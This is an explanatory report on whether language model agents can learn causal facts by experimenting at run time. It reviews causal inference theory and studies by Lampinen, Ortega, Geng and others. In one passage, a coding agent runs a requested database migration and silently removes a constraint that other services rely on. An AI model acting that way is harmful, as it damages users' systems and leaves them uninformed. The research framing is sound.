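# Run-time experimentation by language model agents as a substitute for trained causal knowledge

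## What passive training leaves out and what an experiment can add

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Most of that writing records what people did, saw and concluded. This training is passive because the model learns from the records without taking actions and observing the results. Critics have long argued that passive training leaves a model without knowledge of what its own actions would cause.

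Developers now connect the same models to tools that let them run code, query databases, change settings and read the results. In run-time experimentation, a model chooses actions on a system after training, observes the results and revises its hypothesis while its weights stay fixed. Whether this can make up for what passive training left out is partly a question about causal inference and partly an empirical question about how well current models experiment. The answer matters to scientists who want machines to run experiments, and it bears on an argument in AI safety that models are safer without causal training.

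### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose a website is sometimes slow, and its logs record three quantities: the number of worker processes running (A), the load on the machine (B) and the response time (C). We measure each as a deviation from its average, on a scale where its standard deviation is 10. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. Would running fewer workers make the site faster?

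Perhaps the workers create the load and the load slows the responses. That is a chain, A → B → C, and these equations describe it:

- B = 0.8 × A + noise
- C = 0.5 × B + noise

Or perhaps an automatic controller starts more workers whenever the load rises, and the load also slows the responses. That is a fork, A ← B → C:

- A = 0.8 × B + noise
- C = 0.5 × B + noise

If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a variance of 36 in the equations that have the coefficient 0.8 and 75 in those that have 0.5, the chain and the fork produce exactly the same distribution of A, B and C, so no amount of logged data is enough to tell them apart. In both cases, C averages 4 among records in which A happens to be 10, and A and C are unrelated among records that share the same value of B.

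Suppose an engineer switches off whatever normally controls the number of workers and holds A at 10. In the chain, B rises to an average of 8 and C to an average of 4. In the fork, B and C still average 0, because A affects neither. One reading of C is not enough to tell the chain from the fork, since C varies by 9 or 10 from one reading to the next. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the uncertainty to about 1, which makes 4 easy to distinguish from 0.

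The chain and the fork are both structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from each variable to its direct effects, and an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes and noise. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formally define it as a set of outside variables, a set of inside variables, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside. In the simplest case, it replaces that variable's equation with a constant, here A = 10, and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(C | A = 10) is the distribution of C among records in which A happens to be 10, while P(C | do(A = 10)) is the distribution of C after someone has set A to 10.

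In the fork, B is a confounder of A and C, a common cause that makes them vary together though neither causes the other. Confounding can also distort a real effect or even make it appear reversed. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical case in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. The figures differ because doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps those people but harms the rest.

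Causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, that is, the same facts about which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed. Tests of independence on observed data cannot tell such graphs apart. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical criterion for equivalence. Two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where a collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it from causes that are not themselves linked. The chain and the fork pass this test. So does a reversed chain, A ← B ← C, in which slow responses pile up load and the load triggers new workers. With coefficients that match the same logs, the three graphs give these averages under intervention:

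| Variable set to 10 | Chain (A → B → C) | Fork (A ← B → C) | Reversed chain (A ← B ← C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B = 8, C = 4 | B = 0, C = 0 | B = 0, C = 0 |
| B | A = 0, C = 5 | A = 8, C = 5 | A = 8, C = 0 |
| C | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 4, B = 5 |

Setting A distinguishes the chain from the fork, but not the fork from the reversed chain. Setting B distinguishes all three, so an experimenter who can make only one intervention should set B, even though the engineer's question was about A.

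Observation can sometimes reveal causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes several cases. If there are no hidden common causes, a collider, A → B ← C, produces a pattern that no other graph on three variables produces. If the records also include a time order, observation determines the whole graph under some further conditions. Observation also reveals the direction of the arrows when the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. This last method fails when the noise is Gaussian, which is why the website example uses Gaussian noise.

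### Pearl's argument and the causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this theory and used it to make a well-known criticism of machine learning. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. From lowest to highest, these are association (what seeing X implies about Y), intervention (what would happen to Y if somebody set X), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a past case if something had gone differently). A shop owner, for instance, cannot in general work out from sales records what doubling the price would do, because customers may react to the new price differently from how they reacted when prices rose for other reasons.

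Pearl claims that a system fitted only to observed data stays at the level of association, however much data it has. A better training objective does not remove this limit as long as the system optimizes some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them.

The formal result behind this is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. For any structural causal model, there is always a second model that generates exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about an intervention. If the variables depend on one another at all, the second model can be one in which a single hidden variable drives all of them and there are no arrows between them, so they stay correlated but no longer affect one another. For some models, interventional data do settle every counterfactual question, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution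 has probability zero of being one of them.

One example uses three variables, X, Z and Y, each either 0 or 1. In one model, X passes its value to Z and Z passes it to Y, with some chance of a flip at each step. In the rival model, Y passes its value to Z and Z passes it to X, with the same chance of a flip. Both models produce exactly the same distribution of observations. If the chance of a flip is 10%, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model, but the probability is 0.5 in the rival, where X does not affect Y.

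*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this theorem directly to language models, describing virtually all current ones as "provably restricted" to association because they learn from observational data. That claim goes well beyond what the theorem supports. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, since fairly mild assumptions about the graph often make it possible to calculate an effect from observations alone. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl also withdrew the restriction for systems that learn from text, because text already reports other people's interventions.

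The remaining argument is narrower but probably more important for an agent at work. Nobody has written about the website in the example, so a model may have read many accounts of slow servers and still be unable to tell from these logs whether the causal structure is a chain or a fork.

### Three kinds of causal knowledge

"Causal knowledge" covers at least three different things that training might provide, and separating them makes the dispute over what language models lack easier to resolve.

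People often write down general causal facts, for example that heavy load slows a server or that aspirin relieves headaches, so a model can learn them by reading. In the interview with Mackenzie, Pearl compared the model to a pupil whose teachers had learned only from books, and he granted that one can learn a lot that way.

Experimenting is a skill that includes choosing which variable to set, leaving everything else alone, taking enough readings to distinguish an effect from noise, and knowing what result would count against one's favourite explanation. Passive training could in principle teach this skill, because textbooks describe it and laboratory records show it in use. Whether a model can then apply it to a new system is an empirical question.

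Local facts concern the particular system at hand, such as whether this website's controller is switched on. Training data often lacks them because the system is private, new or recently changed. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways an agent might connect temperature with the resonance frequency of a crystal. The agent could retrieve the link from an encyclopedia or its training data, or it could take measurements, intervene and infer the link from what changes. When the answer is not yet recorded anywhere, only experiment is of much use.

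Training on demonstrations of competent work leaves a similar gap. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to book flights by imitating experts. It sees only successful bookings, never what the site does when someone types an invalid date, so it has little basis for recovering from its first mistake. The paper proposes further training, in which the model tries alternative actions and then learns from records of the results. This fills the gap by changing the model's weights, which run-time experimentation has to leave unchanged.

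Few deployed models have had purely passive training, which complicates the evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score, and its developers adjust the weights to favour the actions that scored well. Pearl placed this at "level one and three-fourths". Such a learner can discover which of the actions it has tried works better, but he held that without a causal model it can infer nothing about an action it has not tried, or about two actions together. Still, reinforcement learning with tools gives a model practice in acting and seeing results, so when a current agent experiments well, we cannot assume that it learned to do so from passive training alone.

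### How an agent could learn a local fact

In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Learn then Bet* (2026) formally defines the agent as a function that takes the interaction history and outputs a passage of reasoning and a tool call. The environment executes the call and produces an observation. The program running the loop then adds the reasoning, the call and the observation to the history and runs the function again on the longer input.

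The function is the same at every step, so if the agent behaves differently after ten experiments than after none, the difference must come from the history. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by its current input, with no change to its weights. In the website example, the history might first hold the logs, then a command that fixes the load at 10, then a hundred readings in which the number of workers has risen by about 8 and the response time by about 5. A model that can reason from those numbers can conclude that the system is a fork and that cutting workers will not help, though neither conclusion was in its training data. But unless someone saves the history or a note of the result, the next session starts without these conclusions.

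An agent can go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about facts it hasn't observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model fitted to records of the expert's play that omit this information learns that every opened box contains a prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box, and the model mistakes its own random choice for evidence about that location.

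The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. P(prize | do(open box 1)) is one half, and the model has reason to conclude that the prize is in the other box only after it opens the box and the frog appears. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The agent loop at least provides this kind of evidence, because it returns an effect after every action.

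The error disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. If the model can observe where the prize is, conditioning on the action and intervening give the same answer. More generally, *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that an ordinary predictive model can learn the effects of actions from logs when no unobserved factor drives both action and outcome, provided the logs cover the relevant actions and situations. So a model can learn a local fact from passive records of a system if those records exist and are complete enough. Experiments are most valuable when the records are missing or incomplete.

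### The substitution claim and its four conditions

Interventional competence is the ability to predict correctly what changing something would do, and to use those predictions to choose actions. The substitution claim is that an agent with no training on the causes and effects of a particular system can experiment at run time and gain the same interventional competence that such training would have given it.

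The claim comes from *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which considers a learner that has only watched an expert. On each new system, the expert sets each variable in turn, notes which others change, and then uses the results to reach a goal. These experiments follow a fixed routine, so the learner can copy them on a system whose causal graph it has never encountered. It then has the same information the expert would have had, and could in principle act just as well. The argument assumes that there are finitely many variables, that they form no causal loops, and that the learner can set all of them. It shows that experiments can substitute for trained causal knowledge, but not how often they do. Four conditions have to hold for the substitution to happen.

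The agent must be able to act on the system, which depends on permissions and what is physically possible as much as on intelligence. An engineer may let an agent read the logs but not operate the controller, and nobody can change some causes, such as the season or a customer's age.

The agent must also choose informative tests. If it only set C in the website example, it could not tell the chain from the fork even after a thousand readings. Stopping too soon causes a similar problem. Agents in Yang and colleagues' synthetic laboratory left about half of their permitted interventions unused in both failed and successful runs.

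Good data help only if the agent draws the right conclusion from them. It has to distinguish real changes from noise, and the effects of its own actions from other changes that happened at the same time. The failed runs that Yang and colleagues examined ended with hypotheses that contradicted measurements the agent had already collected, and running out of experiments did not cause these failures.

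The agent must then use that conclusion in later action. This is a separate requirement because language models sometimes act against what they have correctly concluded. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, make 3,194 moves through a grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. They estimated from the model's internal activations which state it registered, and from its choices how much it valued each state. They then measured how much value each move gave up compared with the best move available on those same estimates. The loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The loss after reasoning was still close to half of the total shortfall of 0.582, and uncertainty about the state accounted for the rest. In three failures they examined closely, the model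 correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way regardless.

Part of the measured gap may be error in the estimated values, which predicted only 45% of the model's moves in cases held back from the fitting, where guessing among four directions would get 25%. The grid was also fully visible, so the model had nothing to discover. The study does show that one small model could have the information and still fail to act on it.

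If any one of the four conditions fails, experimentation cannot substitute for trained causal knowledge, and a poor final score does not show which condition failed. An agent that met each condition 90% of the time, independently, would meet all four about 66% of the time.

### Substitute or complement

Run-time experimentation substitutes for trained causal knowledge if it lets an agent without that knowledge catch up with an agent that has it, and complements it if the better-trained agent gains more from the same experiments. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing agents with and without the training, each with and without the chance to experiment. A study that shows only that agents improve when they can run tests is compatible with both.

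Whether run-time experiments can substitute for trained causal knowledge probably depends on which of the three kinds of knowledge is involved. Substitution is most plausible for local facts, because an experiment can reveal them directly. It is less plausible for the skill of experimenting, because an agent needs some of that skill before its first test. Instructions in the prompt can supply part of it, and an agent may improve with practice during a long session, but it is hard to learn good experimental design from badly designed experiments.

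General facts help mainly by reducing the number of tests an agent has to run. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and six allow 3,781,503. An agent that already knows which links are physically absurd can discard most of these graphs without the tests it would otherwise need to exclude them. Yang and colleagues found something similar when the guidance came from earlier measurements instead. Their agents did badly with interventions alone, and best balanced correct predictions with correct graphs when they could first use such measurements to narrow the possibilities.

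Another advantage of trained knowledge is that it is available before the agent acts. Madapathi describes a coding agent that runs a valid database migration, exactly as the user asked, and silently removes a constraint on which other services depend. The damage appears a step or two later. An agent could discover that dependency by experiment, but running the experiment on the live database would cause the same damage. To avoid this, the agent would need either a copy of the system to test on or prior knowledge that migrations can remove such constraints.

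## Learning to experiment from records of other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model trained only on text can learn from that text how to experiment. They compared the model to someone who reads a textbook of past experiments and then has to run new ones.

### An expert who starts out ignorant

In this argument, an expert sets each variable of an unfamiliar system in turn and then pursues a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible. The expert does this in many systems with different causal graphs, and a learner is trained on the records to predict the expert's next action from everything earlier in the record.

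The expert's routine of tests is the same for every graph, but the choices that serve the goal vary with the graph. The record already contains everything the expert used to make those choices, so the learner needs a rule for turning results into actions and doesn't have to store the new system's graph in its weights. For the website in the previous section, one such rule is to cut the number of workers if raising it made responses slower, and otherwise to leave it alone. The correct action differs between the chain and the fork, and this rule selects it in both cases.

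Pearl's limit on what observed data can establish does not rule this out, because the learner gets data about the new system from its own interventions after training. But the argument does not show whether a real network would learn the general rule or a shortcut that happens to fit the training graphs.

### Five variables and a link missing from training

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on records of an expert's experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph and new causal strengths and noise levels. The expert had five steps to explore, setting one variable to 4 or −4 in each, and then learned which variable to maximize. The training records covered 1,277 graph structures. D never influenced E in these structures, even through other variables, although a common cause could make the two vary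 together. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The network had a separate input and output for each variable, so its design did not by itself let it apply what it learned about A and B to D and E.

On the test graphs, the network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Cruder rules also earn a lot in this task, so the reward alone proves little, and the team compared the network's choices with those of four such rules. One repeats whichever intervention produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another repeats the intervention that changed the goal variable most, but reverses the intervention's sign if the variable decreased. The other two are based on correlation, one controlling for the remaining variables and one not.

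The rules based on raw results can fail. In these graphs, a variable adds up the contributions of its causes, and a negative total shrinks to a fifth of its size. If A affects E with a strength of −2, B affects E with a strength of 0.9, and there is no noise, setting A to 4 gives a total of −8, which shrinks to −1.6. Setting B to 4 gives 3.6, so both rules choose B = 4. But setting A to −4 would bring E to 8, which an agent can predict only if it works out how A acts on E. The network's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four rules.

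The network could not do this without experiments of its own. The team tried removing the exploratory phase from training and testing, and also replacing it with one in which the network only watched the variables fluctuate. Watching worked better than having no exploratory phase, but both versions did much worse than the network that could intervene.

Variety in the records mattered too. With 428 training structures, the network performed less well on the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit. To learn the general rule by imitation, the network evidently needed records of experiments on many differently built systems. A large body of text probably contains such records.

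Setting thousands of variables one at a time is impractical, so scientists use background knowledge to decide which to test. A ten-variable version of the task imitates this: only five variables matter in any episode, a cue marks them, and the expert experiments on those five alone. The network learned to do the same, setting each marked variable once and leaving the others alone, even for sets of five on which it had never seen an experiment. However, the cue was reliable, so the network never had to work out which variables might be relevant.

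### From numbers to words

In a harder task, the network sees images of objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, it earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature counts. For the first three trials it has a wand that can change an object. For example, it can turn one of several identical squares into a circle, pick it up, and learn from the reward whether shape counts. In the last trial it has no wand and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature. Networks trained only to imitate an expert succeeded with new combinations of features, and with starting arrangements harder than any in their training.

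They learned much more readily when, during training, they also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that shape is what counts and this object is the only square. In another task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature counted. Those trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

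Lampinen and colleagues then turned the wand game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete games, which covered only two of the three features that could count. Chinchilla then had to play a game in which the third feature counted. It did well when the example games included either explanations of each test's result or step-by-step reasoning before the final choice, and it was most reliable when they included both. With neither, it had some success in new games about the two familiar features but failed to generalize to the third.

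This is the closest the study comes to a language model experimenting based on what it has read, but the set-up gave Chinchilla a lot of help. The team tried ten prompts on twenty games about the familiar features and kept the best prompt. Chinchilla only had to choose among listed options. The expert in the examples also had to test colour, then shape, then texture every time. When the expert instead stopped experimenting as soon as it had the answer, which is more sensible, Chinchilla did worse, and drastically worse if texture was the missing feature. In that case no example contained more than one failed test, and Chinchilla seems to have needed examples in which the expert kept testing after two failures.

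### Reading about an intervention

The study's broader point is that text contains interventional data. The data in a scientific paper come from interventions, and they are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The same is true of an account of a debugging session in a model's training data. "Passive" describes how the learner gets its data, while "observational" describes how the data were produced, so a passively trained model can have a great deal of interventional data.

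That data is about other systems, and it is often worse than data from a controlled experiment. People restart a server because it is misbehaving, and some faults pass on their own, so "I restarted it and the errors stopped" is weak evidence that restarting helps.

Lampinen and colleagues note several limits to their results. Their graphs are small and have no loops, whereas real causes often feed back on one another over time. There were few possible actions, and the networks had exactly the right inputs and outputs for the task. All the records came from an expert who acted optimally or nearly so, and it can be hard to learn from good examples alone, without correction for mistakes. They expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than models trained only on records.

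### When the expert knows something that the record leaves out

Ortega and colleagues had raised a more serious objection two years earlier. In their example of the prize and the frog, a model that imitates an informed expert mistakes its own random choice for evidence. Another of their examples shows that real outcomes may not soon correct the mistake.

Suppose one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model learns from records of the expert's play that do not identify the best machine. The model then picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing, which should lower the probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best. The table compares the correct calculation, which uses only the outcome, with that of a model that also treats its own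 choice as if the expert had made it.

| Evidence used | Machine 3 is best | Each of the other four is best | Belief that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.65 = 8% |
| Outcome and own choice | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 | 0.03 / 0.09 = 33% |

Losing has raised the model's confidence in machine 3 from 20% to 33%. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles its odds relative to each of the other machines, because the choice counts six to one in its favour and the loss counts three to one against it. After five straight losses, the model would be 89% sure of machine 3, but the correct figure is about 0.1%.

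Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds in which the model made this error. It settled on a wrong machine in two of them, and in one of those it played the same bad machine nineteen times and won five times. In three runs where its choices were treated as interventions, the model explored more and ended up playing mostly the best machine.

More records would not help, because even a complete set would leave out what the expert knew when choosing. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while the expert says, at each point, what the right action would have been. This requires an expert to be available during training, and they described doing the same from records alone as an open problem.

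The networks of Lampinen and colleagues avoided the error because their expert used no information hidden from the learner. The expert explored in an order unrelated to the graph, and afterwards it relied only on results that the learner could also see.

Ordinary text only sometimes records the reasons for actions. A textbook usually gives the reason for each step, but an engineer's command history often does not. The engineer may have gone straight to the faulty file because of an unrecorded conversation, and a model that imitates the history may learn to open some file and then proceed as if the fault were in it. Explanations are valuable because they record the reason for an action.

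Language models make a related error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, then altered the history so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers was wrong. The models made more new errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were still susceptible. As in the case Ortega and colleagues describe, the models took their own past output as a guide when they should not have, though the cause is slightly different because nothing relevant is hidden in this task.

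Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model try to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation of the text, or that the models do better because they no longer see their earlier reasoning.

Reasoning may not be a general cure, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. The effect matters for run-time experimentation because an agent's history may consist largely of failed attempts after a few experiments.

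### How passive current models are

Chinchilla was trained only to predict text, but almost all models in use today have had other training as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining on general text, then "mid-training" on selected mathematics, science and code, then further training that includes reinforcement learning. Mid-training usually still consists of predicting text, but it is meant to instil habits such as checking and backtracking, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

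Some of that text is written by the model itself. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that mid-training a model on its own output improved its results after reinforcement learning. The average share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% without the mid-training.

Researchers can separate what text contributes from what practice contributes only by controlling both. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) did this with small models and artificial arithmetic problems. On problems that the pretraining text had covered well, reinforcement learning made success more reliable but did not extend what the models could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems did extend it. Reinforcement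 learning also carried skills over to problems set in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, if at least 1% of the pretraining data came from that context, but it failed at 0.1%. The models did not use tools, so we can infer little about experimenting from these percentages. But text may well supply the first examples of a strategy for experimenting too, and practice may then make the strategy common.

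Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared imitation with practice in an agent with a search tool, using questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. One copy of a Qwen model with seven billion weights imitated expert records for 200 training problems, while another practised on the same problems and earned a reward for each correct answer. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, the original model solved 77 at least once, the copy that had practised solved 81, and the copy that had imitated experts solved 73.

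The gain over the original model could easily be chance, since it comes from five questions won and one lost. The gap between practice and imitation is less likely to be chance, because the copy that practised solved nine questions that the imitator never did, and the imitator solved only one that the practised copy never did. Zhai and colleagues attribute this gap to self-directed exploration. But they built the expert records from annotations that mark which passages hold the answer, so the expert searched with knowledge that the imitator lacked. The error that Ortega and colleagues describe may therefore explain part of the gap.

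Imitation did better where the expert had no such advantage. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to play slot-machine problems. Some models imitated a standard algorithm that favours machines with a high average payout and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The records showed its calculations, which used only play counts and average payouts that the learner could also see. Other models learned by reinforcement. Both groups performed about as well as the standard algorithms, even over runs six times as long as those in training. Reinforcement learning transferred better than imitation to other kinds of payout. But both groups were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early and fail badly as a result.

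Reinforcement learning can have the same side effect in richer settings. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each model discovered. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5%, so heavily trained models can explore well, though the comparison cannot show which part of its training was responsible.

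The outcome also depends on what the training rewards. When Ye and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for discoveries as well as for completed tasks, a period of free exploration raised its later success rate from 77.2% to 79.5%. The same exploration slightly lowered the success rate of a version trained only to complete tasks.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used practice to teach Qwen3-4B trial and error. The model had up to three attempts at each training task and wrote notes after each failure, and an early attempt earned credit if a later one succeeded. At test time, with its weights fixed, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop.

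Agents that practise after imitating an expert do not always surpass that expert. In *ZeroHero* (2026), small agents first imitated an expert and then practised. After practising, they averaged 14.3 achievements per episode in the survival game Crafter, compared with the expert's 12, but in a simulated web shop the better run ended at 67.2% success against the expert's 70%.

All this makes it hard to draw conclusions about passive training from the models people use. Even when such a model experiments badly, passive training may not be the cause, because training on task rewards can suppress exploration that the model was capable of before. A cleaner test would give the same causal system to one model before and after its reinforcement learning, with no worked examples in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues come fairly close to this, but they tested search instead of causal experiments, and their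 starting model had already been trained to follow instructions.

A model can still count as untrained with respect to a particular system. Reinforcement learning may have taught it how to test a server, but not whether a given website's controller is switched on.

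## Choosing the test or only seeing its result: hidden functions and the object-detector task

An agent that runs its own experiments chooses which interventions to make and sees their results. If only the results matter, an engineer could run the tests, paste the results into the prompt and expect an equally good answer, but if the choosing matters too, the agent has to run the experiments itself.

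### The yoked control

Researchers separate the value of choosing from the value of the data with a yoked control, in which one learner chooses the experiments and another sees the same experiments and results without choosing them. The design comes from animal research. In an experiment described in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), pairs of dogs received the same shocks but only one dog in each pair could end them, and most of the dogs without control did not later learn to escape. The paper applies the design to copies of a language model during training. Copies with no influence over their rewards later learned a new task about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so lacking control did little harm. That result concerns updates to a model's weights, which run-time experimentation does not change.

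People often learn more from tests they choose. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis found that people learned categories faster when they picked the examples themselves. The examples alone did not explain the advantage, which depended on making the decisions. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) considered two explanations. Choosing may make people more attentive, or it may let them collect data that suit their own hypotheses. They favoured the second explanation. For example, an engineer who suspects the load will take readings that settle that question, but those readings may be of little use to a colleague who suspects the network. In the 2014 experiment, the effect of choosing also depended on the structure of the problem.

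Unlike a person's, the output of a language model with fixed weights depends only on its input. If a second copy of the model received the first copy's complete history, including all its reasoning, it would give the same answer, apart from any randomness in how it picks words, even though it had chosen none of the tests. Choosing can therefore help such a model only by changing which data enter the history or by leading the model to write down reasoning that stays there. A yoked control gives both copies the same data, so any gap between them has to come from the rest of the text.

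### Hidden programs, languages and equations

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, ran this comparison with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It had to work out three kinds of hidden function:

- 100 short programs that take a list of numbers, for example one that returns the third number.
- 46 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
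- An equation from economics that gives a basket of goods the value U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), where xᵢ is the amount of each good. The model learned only which of two baskets had the higher value, and had to find the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

The functions had no noise. GPT-4o had to describe each program or language in words, and another version of GPT-4o graded the description from 0 to 10. For the equation, the score measured how close the estimated numbers were to the true ones. The study therefore tests mechanism recovery, which means stating the correct causes and equations of a system rather than only predicting its output.

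When GPT-4o saw only random examples, it stopped improving at about 10, although Geng and colleagues gave it up to 100. Bayesian inference kept improving. This method starts with a probability for every candidate rule and adjusts it according to how well the rule fits each example. GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian method when there were very few examples of a program or language, perhaps because it had seen similar ones in training. The Bayesian method also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a set of candidates that they assumed contained the right answer. Even so, its steady improvement shows that the later examples held information GPT-4o failed to use.

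In another condition, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and could then make up to 50 queries. In each round it could try an input, check a predicted output, or stop. Its scores rose for all three kinds of function and kept rising with more queries. For the languages, this was partly because the random examples were all valid strings, so GPT-4o could only learn what a rule forbids by querying. For example, it learned from a query that ABCCCC breaks the rule of n As, then n Bs, then 2n Cs.

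Geng and colleagues then gave the queries and results to GPT-4o as ordinary observations. It scored lower on all three kinds of function than when it had made the queries itself. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, given the same data, did about as well as with random examples or slightly better, but consistently worse than when it made its own queries. The Bayesian method did not consistently gain from GPT-4o's queries, which suggests the queries were not especially informative in themselves.

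Geng and colleagues conclude that models benefit from testing and refining their own beliefs. However, their control removes the written reasoning as well as the choice. When GPT-4o made its own queries, it stopped after every five to analyse the results and state a hypothesis, and the yoked condition left all of this out. A separate comparison shows how much the written reasoning can matter. GPT-4o chose its own queries in every row of this table, and only what it wrote between them differed:

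| What GPT-4o wrote between queries | Score on programs | Score on languages | Score on equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| A description of its hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Its hypothesis as Python code | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| A free analysis of the results | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis added 3 to 11 points, while having to write Python more than halved the score on programs. Some of these differences may arise because reasoning leads to better queries. Still, much of the yoked gap could arise because the second copy doesn't see the first copy's reasoning. A cleaner control would give the second copy that reasoning, or let it analyse the same results in the same batches of five.

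For the same model, handing over the complete history should close the gap, for the reason given above. The gap is harder to close for Llama because it may start with different hypotheses. An agent that passes its results to another agent should therefore probably pass on its reasoning too. However, Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts in the input lower performance, which is a reason to leave out the worst of that reasoning.

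### Two ways to misread the examples

Two experts examined 20 very low-scoring answers for each kind of function to see what went wrong without queries. The common failures were overcomplication, in which the model proposes a rule more elaborate than the data support, and overlooking, in which it neglects the data or settles for a vague rule.

Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs. In one case, the program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o answered that it sorted the list and returned the third smallest number. The first example refuted this, because the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5, whereas the third smallest number is 51.

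Of the 20 failures on equations, 16 were due to overlooking. GPT-4o typically explained how to fit the weights to the data, then gave plausible numbers without doing the fitting. On languages, 11 failures were due to overlooking, 8 were due to overcomplication and one fitted neither type. When every string was a shorter string repeated three times, GPT-4o reported only that the strings contained repeated patterns.

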